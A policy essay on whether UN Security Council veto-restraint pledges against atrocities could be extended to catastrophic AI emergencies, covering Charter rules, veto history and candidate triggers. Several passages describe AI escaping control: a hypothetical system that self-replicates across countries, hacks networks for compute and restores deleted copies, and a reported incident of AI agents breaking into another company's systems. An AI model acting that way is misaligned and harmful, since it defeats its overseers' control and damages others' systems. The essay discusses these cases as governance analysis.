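# Extending Security Council veto restraint from mass atrocities to catastrophic AI risk

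## The veto, the two atrocity pledges and catastrophic AI risk

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility under the UN Charter for maintaining international peace and security. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms. The other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can defeat a substantive draft resolution by voting against it, a power known as the veto. A veto restraint pledge is a non-binding political promise not to vote against certain drafts in stated circumstances.

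Governments launched two such pledges in 2015, both covering atrocity crimes (genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes). The first is the code of conduct of the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency group, a set of states that campaigns for better Council working methods (the ACT code). The second is a political declaration by France and Mexico (the French-Mexican declaration). Neither mentions artificial intelligence, and nobody appears to have published a draft that would extend the promise to an AI emergency, meaning an event or imminent danger that an AI system causes or makes possible and that is grave enough to threaten international peace and security. Anyone who wants an AI pledge will have to build it from the atrocity texts, so their details matter.

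### How a draft passes, and how one vote stops it

Under Article 27 of the Charter, procedural decisions, such as whether to put an item on the agenda, need any nine votes and cannot be vetoed. Substantive decisions also need nine of the fifteen votes, but a draft fails automatically if any of the five permanent members votes no, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. A permanent member therefore cannot, on its own, keep the Council from discussing an AI emergency, but it can keep the Council from acting on one. In autumn 2026 Russia vetoed a United States draft to renew the UN mission in Western Sahara even though eleven members supported it, two more than it needed, according to allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto*.

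An abstention by a permanent member, unlike a vote against, does not block a draft. Article 27(3) asks for "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which a strict reader might take to mean five votes in favour. But the Council's members settled early on the practice of not treating abstentions as vetoes, and the International Court of Justice accepted it in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, reports that in the decade to 2025 China often abstained on drafts that Russia alone vetoed.

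This is why restraint can be easier for a government than it first seems. A permanent member can keep its pledge by abstaining, even if it dislikes the draft. But a resolution still needs nine votes, so it fails if seven members abstain, even with nobody against it. A pledge by the permanent members alone therefore can't guarantee that a resolution passes.

The Charter contains one limit on self-interested voting. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council acts under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. States have mostly let this duty lapse, and Security Council Report lists reviving it as an option for reform. Reviving it would not affect the decisions that matter most in an emergency, because the duty does not extend to Chapter VII.

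Chapter VII gives the Council its power to compel states. Once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order measures short of force, and if those would be inadequate it can authorise force. The measures in Article 41 include cutting economic relations and "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which was written in 1945 but could easily be read to cover network connections. Under Article 25, all UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, including the great majority that have no seat on it. The Charter's protection for matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction does not block enforcement under Chapter VII, so a government could not refuse a binding order about a data centre on the ground that it is on the state's own territory.

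The Council used this power even during the Cold War, when it imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia from 1966 and a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. Security Council Report notes that these were its only two sanctions regimes of the period. The South African case shows how the veto limits what the Council adopts. Between 1974 and 1981, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which all had strong economic ties to South Africa, jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia.

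The founders gave the great powers the veto on purpose. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any council member could block action, which produced gridlock, and the United States never joined. At Yalta in February 1945, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to limit the veto to the permanent members. When smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference that year, the sponsoring governments replied that the permanent members could not be expected to accept a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". They were thinking of their own armies, which enforcement might well require. Senator Tom Connally, a US delegate, told the objectors that they could go home and report that they had torn up the Charter, and then tore up his copy of the draft.

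From then until the end of 2025, the permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments. Security Council Report attributes 155 of them to the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 to the United States, 30 to the United Kingdom, 21 to China and 18 to France. Vetoes have become more frequent, with 36 in the twenty-five years from 1990 to 2014 and 47 in the next ten. These counts leave out drafts that sponsors weakened or never put to a vote because they expected a veto, and nobody has a good figure for those.

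### Why reformers turned to pledges

Any permanent member can block the obvious remedy, an amendment to Article 27, which gives it the veto. Article 108 requires amendments to win a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and then be ratified by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. Member states have amended the Council's voting rule only once, with effect from 1965, when they enlarged the Council from eleven seats to fifteen and raised the required majority from seven votes to nine, but kept the veto.

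There is little sign that this will change. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed at a summit on 20 November 2026 that the UN needs reform, but an Infobae opinion column, *La cumbre entre Trump, Xi y Putin y la reforma de la ONU* (2026), pointed out that their declaration did not mention the Security Council or the veto. A pledge avoids the amendment procedure because it leaves the legal rule in place and asks governments to promise how they will vote under it. Its weakness is that a permanent member that breaks the promise still casts a valid veto.

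The idea of veto restraint grew out of Kosovo, where NATO intervened in 1999 without Council authorisation because it expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it. That November the French foreign ministry's planning staff wrote memos recommending a political declaration rather than a Charter amendment, which faced legal and procedural hurdles. *The Responsibility Not to Veto* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2018) recounts this from the ministry's archives; its author later worked on the French proposal. In December 2001 an international commission on intervention, launched by Canada, took up the idea in the report that introduced the "responsibility to protect", with an exception for cases that touch a permanent member's vital interests. At the 2005 World Summit governments endorsed the responsibility to protect but dropped the language on the veto, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and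 the United States. Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland then took a draft resolution to the General Assembly. They withdrew it in May 2012 facing strong opposition from the permanent members, after the UN's chief lawyer had advised that it would need two-thirds of UN members rather than a simple majority. France revived its own plan four months later. The ACT group, formed in 2013, took over the small states' cause and held back a resolution of its own to give France time. Both pledges were public by October 2015.

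### The two texts side by side

The full ACT code is an annex to the United Nations' *Letter dated 14 December 2015 from the Permanent Representative of Liechtenstein* (2015), which Ambassador Christian Wenaweser sent to the Secretary-General. France and Mexico's declaration, the *Political statement on the suspension of the veto*, fits on one page.

| | ACT code | French-Mexican declaration |
|---|---|---|
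| Whose votes it covers | Those of any supporting state that sits on the Council, now or in the future | Those of the permanent members only |
| Key wording | Supporters pledge "to not vote against a credible draft resolution" | Permanent members "would refrain from using the veto in case of mass atrocities" |
| Crimes that count | Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, the last "in particular" when part of a plan or policy or of large-scale commission | Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes on a large scale |
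| Prevention | Covers action to prevent the crimes as well as to end them | The same |
| Secretary-General | Supporters invite warnings and promise to take them into account | No mention |

The difference in whose votes count matters in practice because an elected member has no veto, but by voting against a draft it still denies the sponsors a vote they might otherwise have won. They need nine, which is hard to reach in a divided Council. The ACT code therefore asks the same thing of Costa Rica as of France. Its supporters also make a broader promise to support timely and decisive action. Abstaining is hard to reconcile with that promise, but only the narrower promise about voting is specific enough to check. Even that is hard to check, because it is qualified by the word "credible", which the code does not define.

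Read literally, the declaration is weaker in one respect than its reputation suggests, because its signatories only "welcome and support" an initiative to propose a voluntary agreement among the permanent members. No such agreement exists. The sponsors, France and Mexico, nevertheless treat a signature as a commitment. When the United Kingdom joined, they described it as the second permanent member to take on the voluntary commitment, according to Swissinfo's *Reino Unido apoya una iniciativa franco-mexicana para limitar el veto*. Their reading is probably the one that matters in diplomacy. But a drafter who wants an AI pledge to apply to each state from the day it signs would do better to copy the first-person form of the ACT code ("We… pledge") than the declaration's conditional wording.

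The ACT code can apply without an assessment from the Secretary-General. Its supporters invite the Secretary-General to use the UN's early-warning capacities to bring to the Council situations that involve atrocity crimes or are likely to lead to them, and they promise to take such an assessment into account fully and promptly. Wenaweser explains in the letter that the facts on the ground trigger the code, once a supporting state has assessed the relevant information, and that the Secretary-General's view would "carry great weight". Each government therefore decides when its own promise applies.

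France has considered giving the Secretary-General a larger role, including making a formal finding at the request of fifty member states, but the public declaration includes none of this. The idea appears in a longer French working paper that circulated among the permanent members in 2014 and 2015 and was still confidential when Jeangène Vilmer wrote about it. He reports that by May 2015 the French had replaced the phrase "code of conduct", which critics thought too legal, with "declaration of intent", added prevention, and set a time limit on the promise not to veto. The permanent members' lawyers had evidently read the draft closely, and they would read an AI text at least as closely.

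### Support at the end of 2026

The ACT code started with 107 supporters in December 2015. In March 2026, Security Council Report counted 130 member states and two observers, the Holy See and the State of Palestine, as supporters. France and the United Kingdom were the only permanent Council members among them.

The declaration trailed for years and then caught up quickly. It had 107 signatories in March 2026 and 128 on 21 September, when the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, announced his country's support at a ministerial meeting in New York, according to the sponsors' joint statement, reported by Infobae. The French foreign ministry counted twenty other new supporters during the year, from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, according to allAfrica's *UK Joins Call to Limit UN Security Council Veto* (2026).

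In September the declaration had 128 signatories, one short of two-thirds of the UN's 193 members. France had hoped to reach two-thirds before the General Assembly opened that month, according to AFPBB News' *安保理常任理事国の拒否権制限する決議案、英国も賛同* (2026). The declaration seems not to have reached that threshold since. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Россия поставила жесткое условие по ООН*, a November article on Russia's refusal to accept any limit on the veto, still gave the figure as 128, and news coverage up to 3 December shows neither a 129th signatory nor an Assembly vote on the declaration.

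A 129th signature would change less than the attention to it suggests. The text is a declaration open for signature, though some press reports call it a draft resolution that two-thirds of the members could adopt. Swissinfo more accurately calls the threshold symbolic. A General Assembly resolution in the same words would not bind the permanent members either. Article 108 also requires two-thirds of the members for a Charter amendment, but China, Russia and the United States would still have to ratify it, and none of them has joined either pledge. France and the United Kingdom, the two permanent members that have joined both, had already stopped using the veto when they did so. They last cast one on 23 December 1989, when they and the United States blocked a condemnation of the American invasion of Panama.

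### Catastrophic AI risk, and why the Council might be asked to act

Catastrophic AI risk is the danger that AI systems will cause, or help people cause, death or disruption on a very large scale. It covers many scenarios, most of which fall into two categories.

In deliberate misuse, people use an AI system to do great harm. Suppose a small group with modest training gets an AI model to guide it step by step through making a contagious virus, then releases it in an airport. The model does what its users ask, and it is dangerous because it helps them make something that once required a state laboratory.

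In loss of human control, an AI system acts in a way that nobody responsible for it wants, and they cannot stop it. In another example, a developer sets a highly capable system to work on a long computing project. The system copies itself to servers in several countries, breaks into other networks to get more computing power, and restores its copies whenever engineers delete them. Nobody intends any of this, and there may be no culprit in the ordinary sense.

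Misuse and loss of control can occur together, for instance when thieves steal a model and then lose control of it. The distinction is still useful at the Council because it affects whom a resolution would address. In cases of misuse, the Council can name perpetrators and act to cut their supply lines, as it is used to doing. If control is lost, a resolution would mainly address governments, above all the host state, meaning the state with jurisdiction over the developer, the computing site or the AI system at the centre of the emergency.

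In either case, governments might turn to the Council because it can order every state to do the same thing at once. If copies of a dangerous system are running in a dozen countries, shutting it down in eleven of them may achieve nothing. Treaties take years and bind only the states that join, while a Chapter VII decision binds every state as soon as the Council adopts it. The Council has also recognized threats other than military attacks by states. In 2004 it used Chapter VII to require all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups, and in 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. An engineered epidemic would closely resemble both precedents, while a runaway AI system would be less like them.

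The harder cases are those in which a host state cannot contain the danger or will not admit it exists. Other governments might then want the Council to send inspectors to a computing site, halt shipments of advanced chips or, at the extreme, authorize force to disable the site. Without a resolution, they would have to choose between doing nothing and acting without the Council's authorization, as NATO did over Kosovo.

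Governments would not necessarily go to the Council first. A runaway system might do its damage in hours, while diplomats can spend days negotiating a single paragraph. The Council has no technical staff able to judge whether a model is out of control, and the governments concerned might prefer a telephone call to a public meeting. The case for going to the Council is probably strongest in emergencies that build up or continue over weeks, where the facts are clear enough to act on but a host state's cooperation is missing.

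At least one permanent member has discussed AI and veto restraint in the same speech. In late October 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Senate that France could not protect its people from war, artificial intelligence, climate change and epidemics without the cooperation the UN makes possible, as Sada El-Balad's *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي* reported. He also defended the effort to restrain the veto, which he said was meant to protect civilians under attack.

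## Whether the case for restraint over atrocities applies to AI emergencies

The supporters of the atrocity pledges rarely spell out the argument behind them, probably because most people accept it on first hearing. The fullest statement comes from Evans, in *The French Veto Restraint Proposal*, a speech he gave in Paris in January 2015, while France was trying to win over the other permanent members. Gareth Evans is a former Australian foreign minister who co-chaired the commission that introduced the responsibility to protect. His speech and the two 2015 texts together yield five premises:

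1. The harm is so grave that no ordinary national interest justifies blocking action against it.
2. The wrong has an agreed legal definition, so a government knows what it is promising.
3. Outsiders can recognise the wrong when it happens.
4. Council action would help, and delay costs lives.
5. The state casting the veto is usually shielding another government, so it gives up little by holding back.

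The five don't all hold for AI emergencies, so a drafter would need to do more than add a few words to the existing texts. Some hold for deliberate misuse of AI but not when people lose control of a system.

### Grave harm, and the interests on the other side

The worst AI emergencies are easily grave enough to qualify for veto restraint. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the Council on 23 September 2026 that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, described a threat that no Council member could contain alone. If he is right, the permanent members' own people are in danger, which gives those members a reason for restraint that they seldom have in atrocity cases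 such as Syria, where the Council's failure to act put hardly anyone in Moscow or Beijing at risk of death.

But the premise compares the harm with the interest a government would sacrifice to prevent it, and that interest looks much greater with AI. Evans finds it hard to see how the vetoed drafts on Myanmar, Zimbabwe and Syria could have put the vital interests of China or Russia at risk. A draft ordering a leading AI developer to shut down its best system would affect the vital interests of its home country, or at least that country's government could credibly say so. A massacre produces nothing anyone wants to keep, whereas an AI system that alarms its engineers may also be earning billions and doing military work. The day before Amodei spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China in AI and that he would not stifle something "bigger than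 the Industrial Revolution".

The harm may also lie in the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a one in a hundred chance of causing a million deaths. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, more than were killed at Srebrenica in 1995. Someone who accepts that estimate has as strong a reason to act as in many atrocity cases. But a government that thinks the chance is one in a million would put the expected toll at one death, and could veto a costly shutdown in good faith. Moral pressure would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about a forecast.

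### A danger without a crime, and perhaps without a culprit

The 1948 Genocide Convention, which all five permanent members have joined, defines genocide. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, defines all three atrocity crimes, but China, Russia and the United States have not joined it. These definitions limit what a signatory has promised and establish that the conduct is wrong whoever commits it.

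Treaties define mass atrocities as crimes, but no treaty does this for AI emergencies. Older law can still apply to misuse. For example, a group that makes a contagious virus is building a biological weapon whether it learned the method from a model or from a textbook. No such law covers loss of control. The engineers may have obeyed every rule in their country, and no one can put the system itself on trial.

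The lack of a legally defined crime matters less than it first appears. Legal definitions have not ended the argument even over atrocities. Jeangène Vilmer reports that China insists the crimes are relative and that the Council should decide case by case. The Council also doesn't need a crime to act. Under Article 39 of the Charter, a threat to the peace is enough, and a threat can exist without a guilty party. A drafter could therefore base an AI pledge on danger rather than guilt. However, *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the article's meaning for AI among the questions that the Council has left underdeveloped.

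On Jeangène Vilmer's account, France aimed less to get all five permanent members to agree than to make improper vetoes politically damaging. Much of that damage comes from the shame of siding with a government that murders civilians. The pressure would be weaker after an AI accident, because a permanent member that vetoes help may look reckless but not complicit. On the other hand, a host state may find it much easier to accept a resolution that accuses nobody.

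### What outsiders would be able to see

Atrocities leave refugees, graves and burned villages that satellites can photograph. Governments still argue over who is responsible, but they rarely argue for long about whether people are dying.

The developer of a runaway AI system and its host state would hold nearly all the evidence, which would mostly be server logs and engineers' testimony. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council's founders designed it for identifiable actors, attributable conduct and threats its members can recognise, while AI brings in private companies and systems whose workings are hard to observe. An engineered epidemic would be easier to see, because patients would fill hospitals, but investigators might need months to establish that the culprits had used an AI model, and they might never establish it. A pledge that applied only after someone had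 proved AI's role would be useless for most of the epidemic.

Agreeing on warning signs would be even harder. The 2015 pledges cover prevention, and Evans wanted the agreement to reach populations at "imminent risk". Governments can learn the warning signs of mass killing from earlier cases, such as the hate broadcasts and the arming of militias before the Rwandan genocide. Nobody has yet seen a catastrophe caused by loss of control of AI, so there is no comparable set of signs that rival governments accept. The Council has also had little practice with the problem. It heard about loss of control in September, but when it returned to AI on 24 November its main concerns were targeting, drones and disinformation, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported. Those are mostly uses of AI in wars between known parties.

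### Whether Council action would help

Evans argues that the Council's long failure even to condemn the violence in Syria helped start and prolong the carnage. He therefore wanted veto restraint to cover any action, from a statement of blame to the use of force. That makes sense where killers, or the governments that arm them, care about being isolated. It is poorly suited to a runaway AI system, which condemnation would not slow down. A binding order could help if it required governments to disconnect the machines, preserve the records and admit inspectors. An AI pledge would therefore be most useful for the strongest measures, which permanent members are also most reluctant to give up control over.

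The argument that delay is harmful, at least, applies well to AI emergencies. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014, the Secretary-General told the Council that cases were doubling every three weeks. At that rate, six weeks of argument would have meant about four times as many patients. Software can copy itself much faster, so delay could do even more harm, at least in emergencies slow enough for the Council to act on.

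Council action can also do harm. Jeangène Vilmer concedes that a permanent member may have an honest reason to veto a military intervention if it expects the intervention to kill more civilians than it saves. Similarly, in an AI emergency, the Council might respond to a false alarm by ordering the disconnection of data centres that also run hospital records and payment systems. False alarms are probably a bigger worry with AI than with atrocities, because the Council would often be relying on a technical judgement that its members could not check for themselves.

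### Who would be shielding whom

Most of the vetoes that angered supporters of the atrocity pledges protected a state other than the one casting the veto. China and Russia blocked draft resolutions on Syria, and according to Jeangène Vilmer, the United States has used its veto since the Cold War almost exclusively to protect Israel. Russia's vetoes over its own war in Ukraine are an exception.

France's original proposal would have let a permanent member keep its veto where its vital national interests were at stake. Evans disliked this exception but thought it politically necessary, and he believed few real atrocity cases would support a credible claim to it. For AI, the exception could cover the central case, because the United States and China dominate AI development and a serious loss of control seems most likely where the most capable systems are.

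The premise is more plausible when the host is not a permanent member. Suppose a runaway system were operating at a large computing site in the Gulf that American companies built and supply. A US veto of an inspection there would shield a partner, much as in the atrocity cases, and a pledge might change the US decision. At the other extreme, hardly any government would want to shield a small terrorist group that misused AI, so a promise not to veto would be easy to make but would add little.

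### Four votes on dangers that were not atrocities

The Council has already voted on several dangers that don't fit the atrocity model, and these votes are better evidence of how governments behave than the premises of the case for restraint are.

| Subject of the draft | Date of vote | For, against, abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | 18 September 2014 | 15, 0, 0 | Adopted as resolution 2177 |
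| COVID-19 and a global ceasefire | 1 July 2020 | 15, 0, 0 | Adopted as resolution 2532 |
| Climate change and security | 13 December 2021 | 12, 2, 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| Weapons of mass destruction in outer space | 24 April 2024 | 13, 1, 1 | Vetoed by Russia |

The Council's response to Ebola is the encouraging case. Its finding that the outbreak threatened international peace and security was its first about a health issue, according to the Global Observatory. The American representative counted 130 co-sponsors for the resolution, then a record, and the Global Observatory gives 134. The circumstances were also very favourable. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), which includes the resolution's full text, shows that the presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had written to ask for international help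 on 29 August, twenty days before the vote. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council that Ebola "was not the making of any of our countries". The resolution encouraged, urged and called on governments to send medical staff and reopen their borders, but did not compel them to do so.

The Security Council could respond to an AI emergency as it did to Ebola if the host state asked for help and nobody blamed that state. The absence of a culprit would then make agreement easier. But no permanent member would be likely to use its veto in that situation, so the Ebola response is weak evidence about cases where a pledge of restraint would be needed.

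COVID-19 was also a disease, and the Council still took more than three months to agree on a resolution, which was mostly about wars. It demanded a general ceasefire and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, in support of the Secretary-General's 23 March appeal. Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020) describes the disputes over the text. The United States wanted it to link the virus's origin explicitly to China, while China and South Africa had questioned whether a pandemic was the Council's business. France got the United States and China to accept the name COVID-19, but they then disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN health agency, whose American funding Trump had halted in April. China insisted on mentioning it and the United States refused. On 7 May the drafters, France and Tunisia, proposed a vaguer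 reference to "specialized health agencies", which the United States also rejected.

The eventual compromise referred to the WHO only indirectly, by noting that the Council had considered a General Assembly resolution that names it. By the time the Council adopted the compromise, 111 days had passed since the WHO declared a pandemic (United Nations, *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN’s global humanitarian ceasefire call*, 2020), and the WHO's count of deaths had passed 500,000 (UN News, 2020). The Council's finding was also weaker than the one on Ebola. Negri's *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532* records that the Council determined only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace and security.

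The shared danger of COVID-19 did not produce agreement, which weakens the hope that permanent members will cooperate on AI because their own people are at risk. An AI draft could easily be stuck for weeks over whether to name a company, a country or a UN panel. A promise not to veto would probably have mattered even though nobody vetoed the COVID-19 text. If the United States had made one, France and Tunisia could have put their May compromise to a vote and let the Americans abstain. Instead, they had to keep negotiating until every permanent member was satisfied.

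Ireland and Niger's climate draft failed even though 113 UN members co-sponsored it, the second-highest total in the Council's history according to Ganesan (2022) in *The UN Security Council and Climate Security*. The draft would have made climate-related security risk a regular part of the Council's conflict-prevention work, rather than addressing a particular emergency. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained, and their envoys argued that the subject belonged in broader UN bodies, according to PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*.

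The same objection applies to AI. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in September that dialogue there must not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Moving the subject elsewhere would not produce consensus either. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft on the governance of civilian AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A pledge for emergencies is less open to the objection than the climate draft was, provided it gives the Council no standing role in overseeing AI. The effects of a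 veto would also differ. Krampe and de Coning, who study peace and security at research institutes in Stockholm and Oslo, expected Russia's veto to delay formal recognition of the climate issue by a year or two while the UN's practical work went on. In an AI emergency, a much shorter delay could make any response too late.

The outer-space vote is the closest of the four to the hard case for AI. The United States and Japan proposed a draft affirming the ban on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, which was already in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Sixty-five states co-sponsored the draft, but Russia vetoed it, casting the only vote against, and China abstained. The veto fuelled concern that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon (Kuramitsu, *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*, 2024). The American ambassador asked why a government that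 was following the rules would block a text that supported them (Arab News, *Russia vetoes a UN resolution*, 2024), though the draft also called on states to accept the need for verification.

In this case Russia, whose own programme was under suspicion, used its veto despite an agreed legal definition. A treaty defining AI emergencies would therefore help a drafter less than one might hope. Russia also made its refusal look respectable by proposing its own draft against all weapons in space, which failed on 20 May by seven votes to seven with one abstention. A host state facing an AI resolution could similarly offer a broader text covering every country's AI systems, which would sound fairer but have no chance of passing.

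### Whether an AI pledge would weaken the atrocity norm

Even someone who wants the Council to act on AI might prefer to leave the atrocity pledges unchanged. Governments fought hard over the reach of the responsibility to protect before the 2005 World Summit, and they settled on genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. Evans urged France to keep its language close to that settlement and to avoid any term with a potentially broader application. His reasoning applies directly to an AI pledge, although he was not thinking of AI and nobody seems to have published this objection to one. Almost everybody agrees that genocide is wrong, but if the same document also covered a contested and partly speculative danger, governments could use their doubts about AI to hedge on genocide.

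A separate instrument would address that worry. States that have signed the 2015 texts would not need to reopen them, and the atrocity commitments would remain unchanged if the AI pledge failed. This seems right about the wording of the commitments, and it is enough to rule out simply amending either text.

China and Russia argue that any limit on the veto, even a voluntary one, will lead to another and eventually call the veto itself into question. An AI pledge would seem to prove them right, whichever document it appeared in, and the 113 states that backed the climate draft could then fairly ask for a pledge on climate. Jeangène Vilmer advised France to reply that restraint protects the veto, because repeated obstruction weakens the Council's authority. That reply is most convincing when exceptions are few and clearly extreme, so each new category weakens it a little. Still, an AI pledge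 can't lose China's and Russia's support for the atrocity pledges, because they already reject them. The greater concern is that existing signatories, especially France and the United Kingdom, might back away, but a narrow text would give them little reason to.

A separate instrument could also give a permanent member a way around the 2015 pledges. If a government used AI to select and kill members of an ethnic group, that would be genocide, and the pledges would apply. But a permanent member that wanted to protect the government could call it an AI matter and claim that only the newer, perhaps weaker, promise governs its vote. The drafter can close this gap with a sentence such as "Nothing in this declaration limits existing commitments on atrocity crimes, including crimes that people commit with AI systems."

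### Design requirements

A workable AI pledge would need at least the following.

- **Its own document.** It should include a sentence like the one above protecting the atrocity commitments, and it should not claim that an AI accident is morally equivalent to genocide.
- **A trigger based on danger.** The pledge should apply without a finding that anyone broke the law, and without proof of exactly how an AI system contributed. It does need a high threshold of harm and likelihood, because there is no established crime to limit it.
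- **Specific emergencies only.** A promise covering "AI and security" in general would run into the objection that sank the climate draft.
- **Facts from outside the host state.** Rival governments need some source of technical judgement that they do not control and are still prepared to believe.
- **Limits on the measures.** Signatories should be free to oppose orders that are out of proportion to the danger, but a dispute over blame or over which agency to name should not be enough to release them from the promise.
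- **An express rule for permanent members that are themselves hosts.** If the text is silent, or falls back on "vital national interests", each will assume that its own emergencies are exempt.

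## Defining the trigger

A pledge based on danger needs a trigger, the condition under which it applies. Drafters of the atrocity pledges could take theirs from criminal law, but they still had several formulas to choose from. Evans listed some in 2015, including France's "a mass crime" and a UN panel's "large-scale human rights abuses", before proposing his own, which covered populations "experiencing, or at imminent risk of" atrocity crimes. Drafters of an AI pledge have no treaty language to borrow and must first decide what sort of condition the trigger should be.

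The five main candidates for the trigger are harm that has already happened; a specified event, such as a system acting beyond its operator's control across a border; a threshold of capability or computing power; conduct by a government, such as breaking an agreed limit or turning inspectors away; and a forecast of imminent harm. They differ in how early they apply, whether outsiders can tell when they apply, how easily a government can game them, and which states they affect.

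### Harm that has already happened

Deaths are the easiest thing for outsiders to verify, and lawmakers have already put numbers on them. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, is the obvious place to start. In the text as enacted, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

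- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set the bar at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's figures. It adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Without that rule, a drop in share prices after an AI accident could meet the billion-dollar test by itself.

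The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, sets no minimum number of victims for a "serious incident", so a single death is enough to require a report. The code uses the Act's definitions where they exist, but its reporting deadlines show which events count. In the copy published as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

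All of these thresholds are far too low for the Security Council. Legislators chose them to decide when a company should write to a regulator or plan for a risk, a much smaller step than ordering a state to shut down a data centre. A drafter could choose a higher number, such as 1,000 deaths in at least two countries, but a phrase like "on a large scale", which the French-Mexican declaration uses for the crimes it covers, is probably better. A fixed number would reward a government for undercounting, and diplomats would spend the first days of an emergency arguing about the death toll.

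The bigger problem is that a harm trigger comes late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineered virus kills 1% of the people it infects, three weeks after infection, and that infections double every five days. By the time 1,000 people had died, the number infected would have grown from 100,000 three weeks earlier to about 1.8 million, most of whom the trigger would not help.

This definition is at least fair, because it treats a laboratory in California and one in a small country alike. Copying the definitions in the two US state laws would lose this advantage, because both exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". That exclusion makes sense in a US state law, but a similar one in an international pledge would exempt every host state's own military and intelligence systems.

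### A specified event

A system may escape its operator's control well before anyone dies, so a trigger based on loss of control can apply sooner. But loss of control is hard to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, defines it strictly as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a much looser definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The EU code's definition falls in between, with humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

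Under a loose definition, loss of control happens all the time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control from public information, points out that a chatbot bypassing one of its guardrails technically qualifies. Some researchers have responded by dividing loss of control into grades. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, separates mere deviation from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale of warning levels that ends at level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs at scale.

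The strict definition suits a veto pledge best. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it for a similar reason, to keep emergency planning focused on catastrophes. But nobody can know that regaining control is impossible until every attempt has failed, and by then a resolution could only limit the damage. The Council would be most useful when regaining control is extremely costly but still possible, especially if it requires a dozen governments to switch off machines at the same time. A drafter could make this easier to check by adding a time limit, for example that the operator has known about the problem for 72 hours and has not stopped the system. That would be too long for a system that spreads in minutes, though the Council could hardly act in time in that case.

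Outsiders may see an event without knowing what caused it. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack and disclosed this on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

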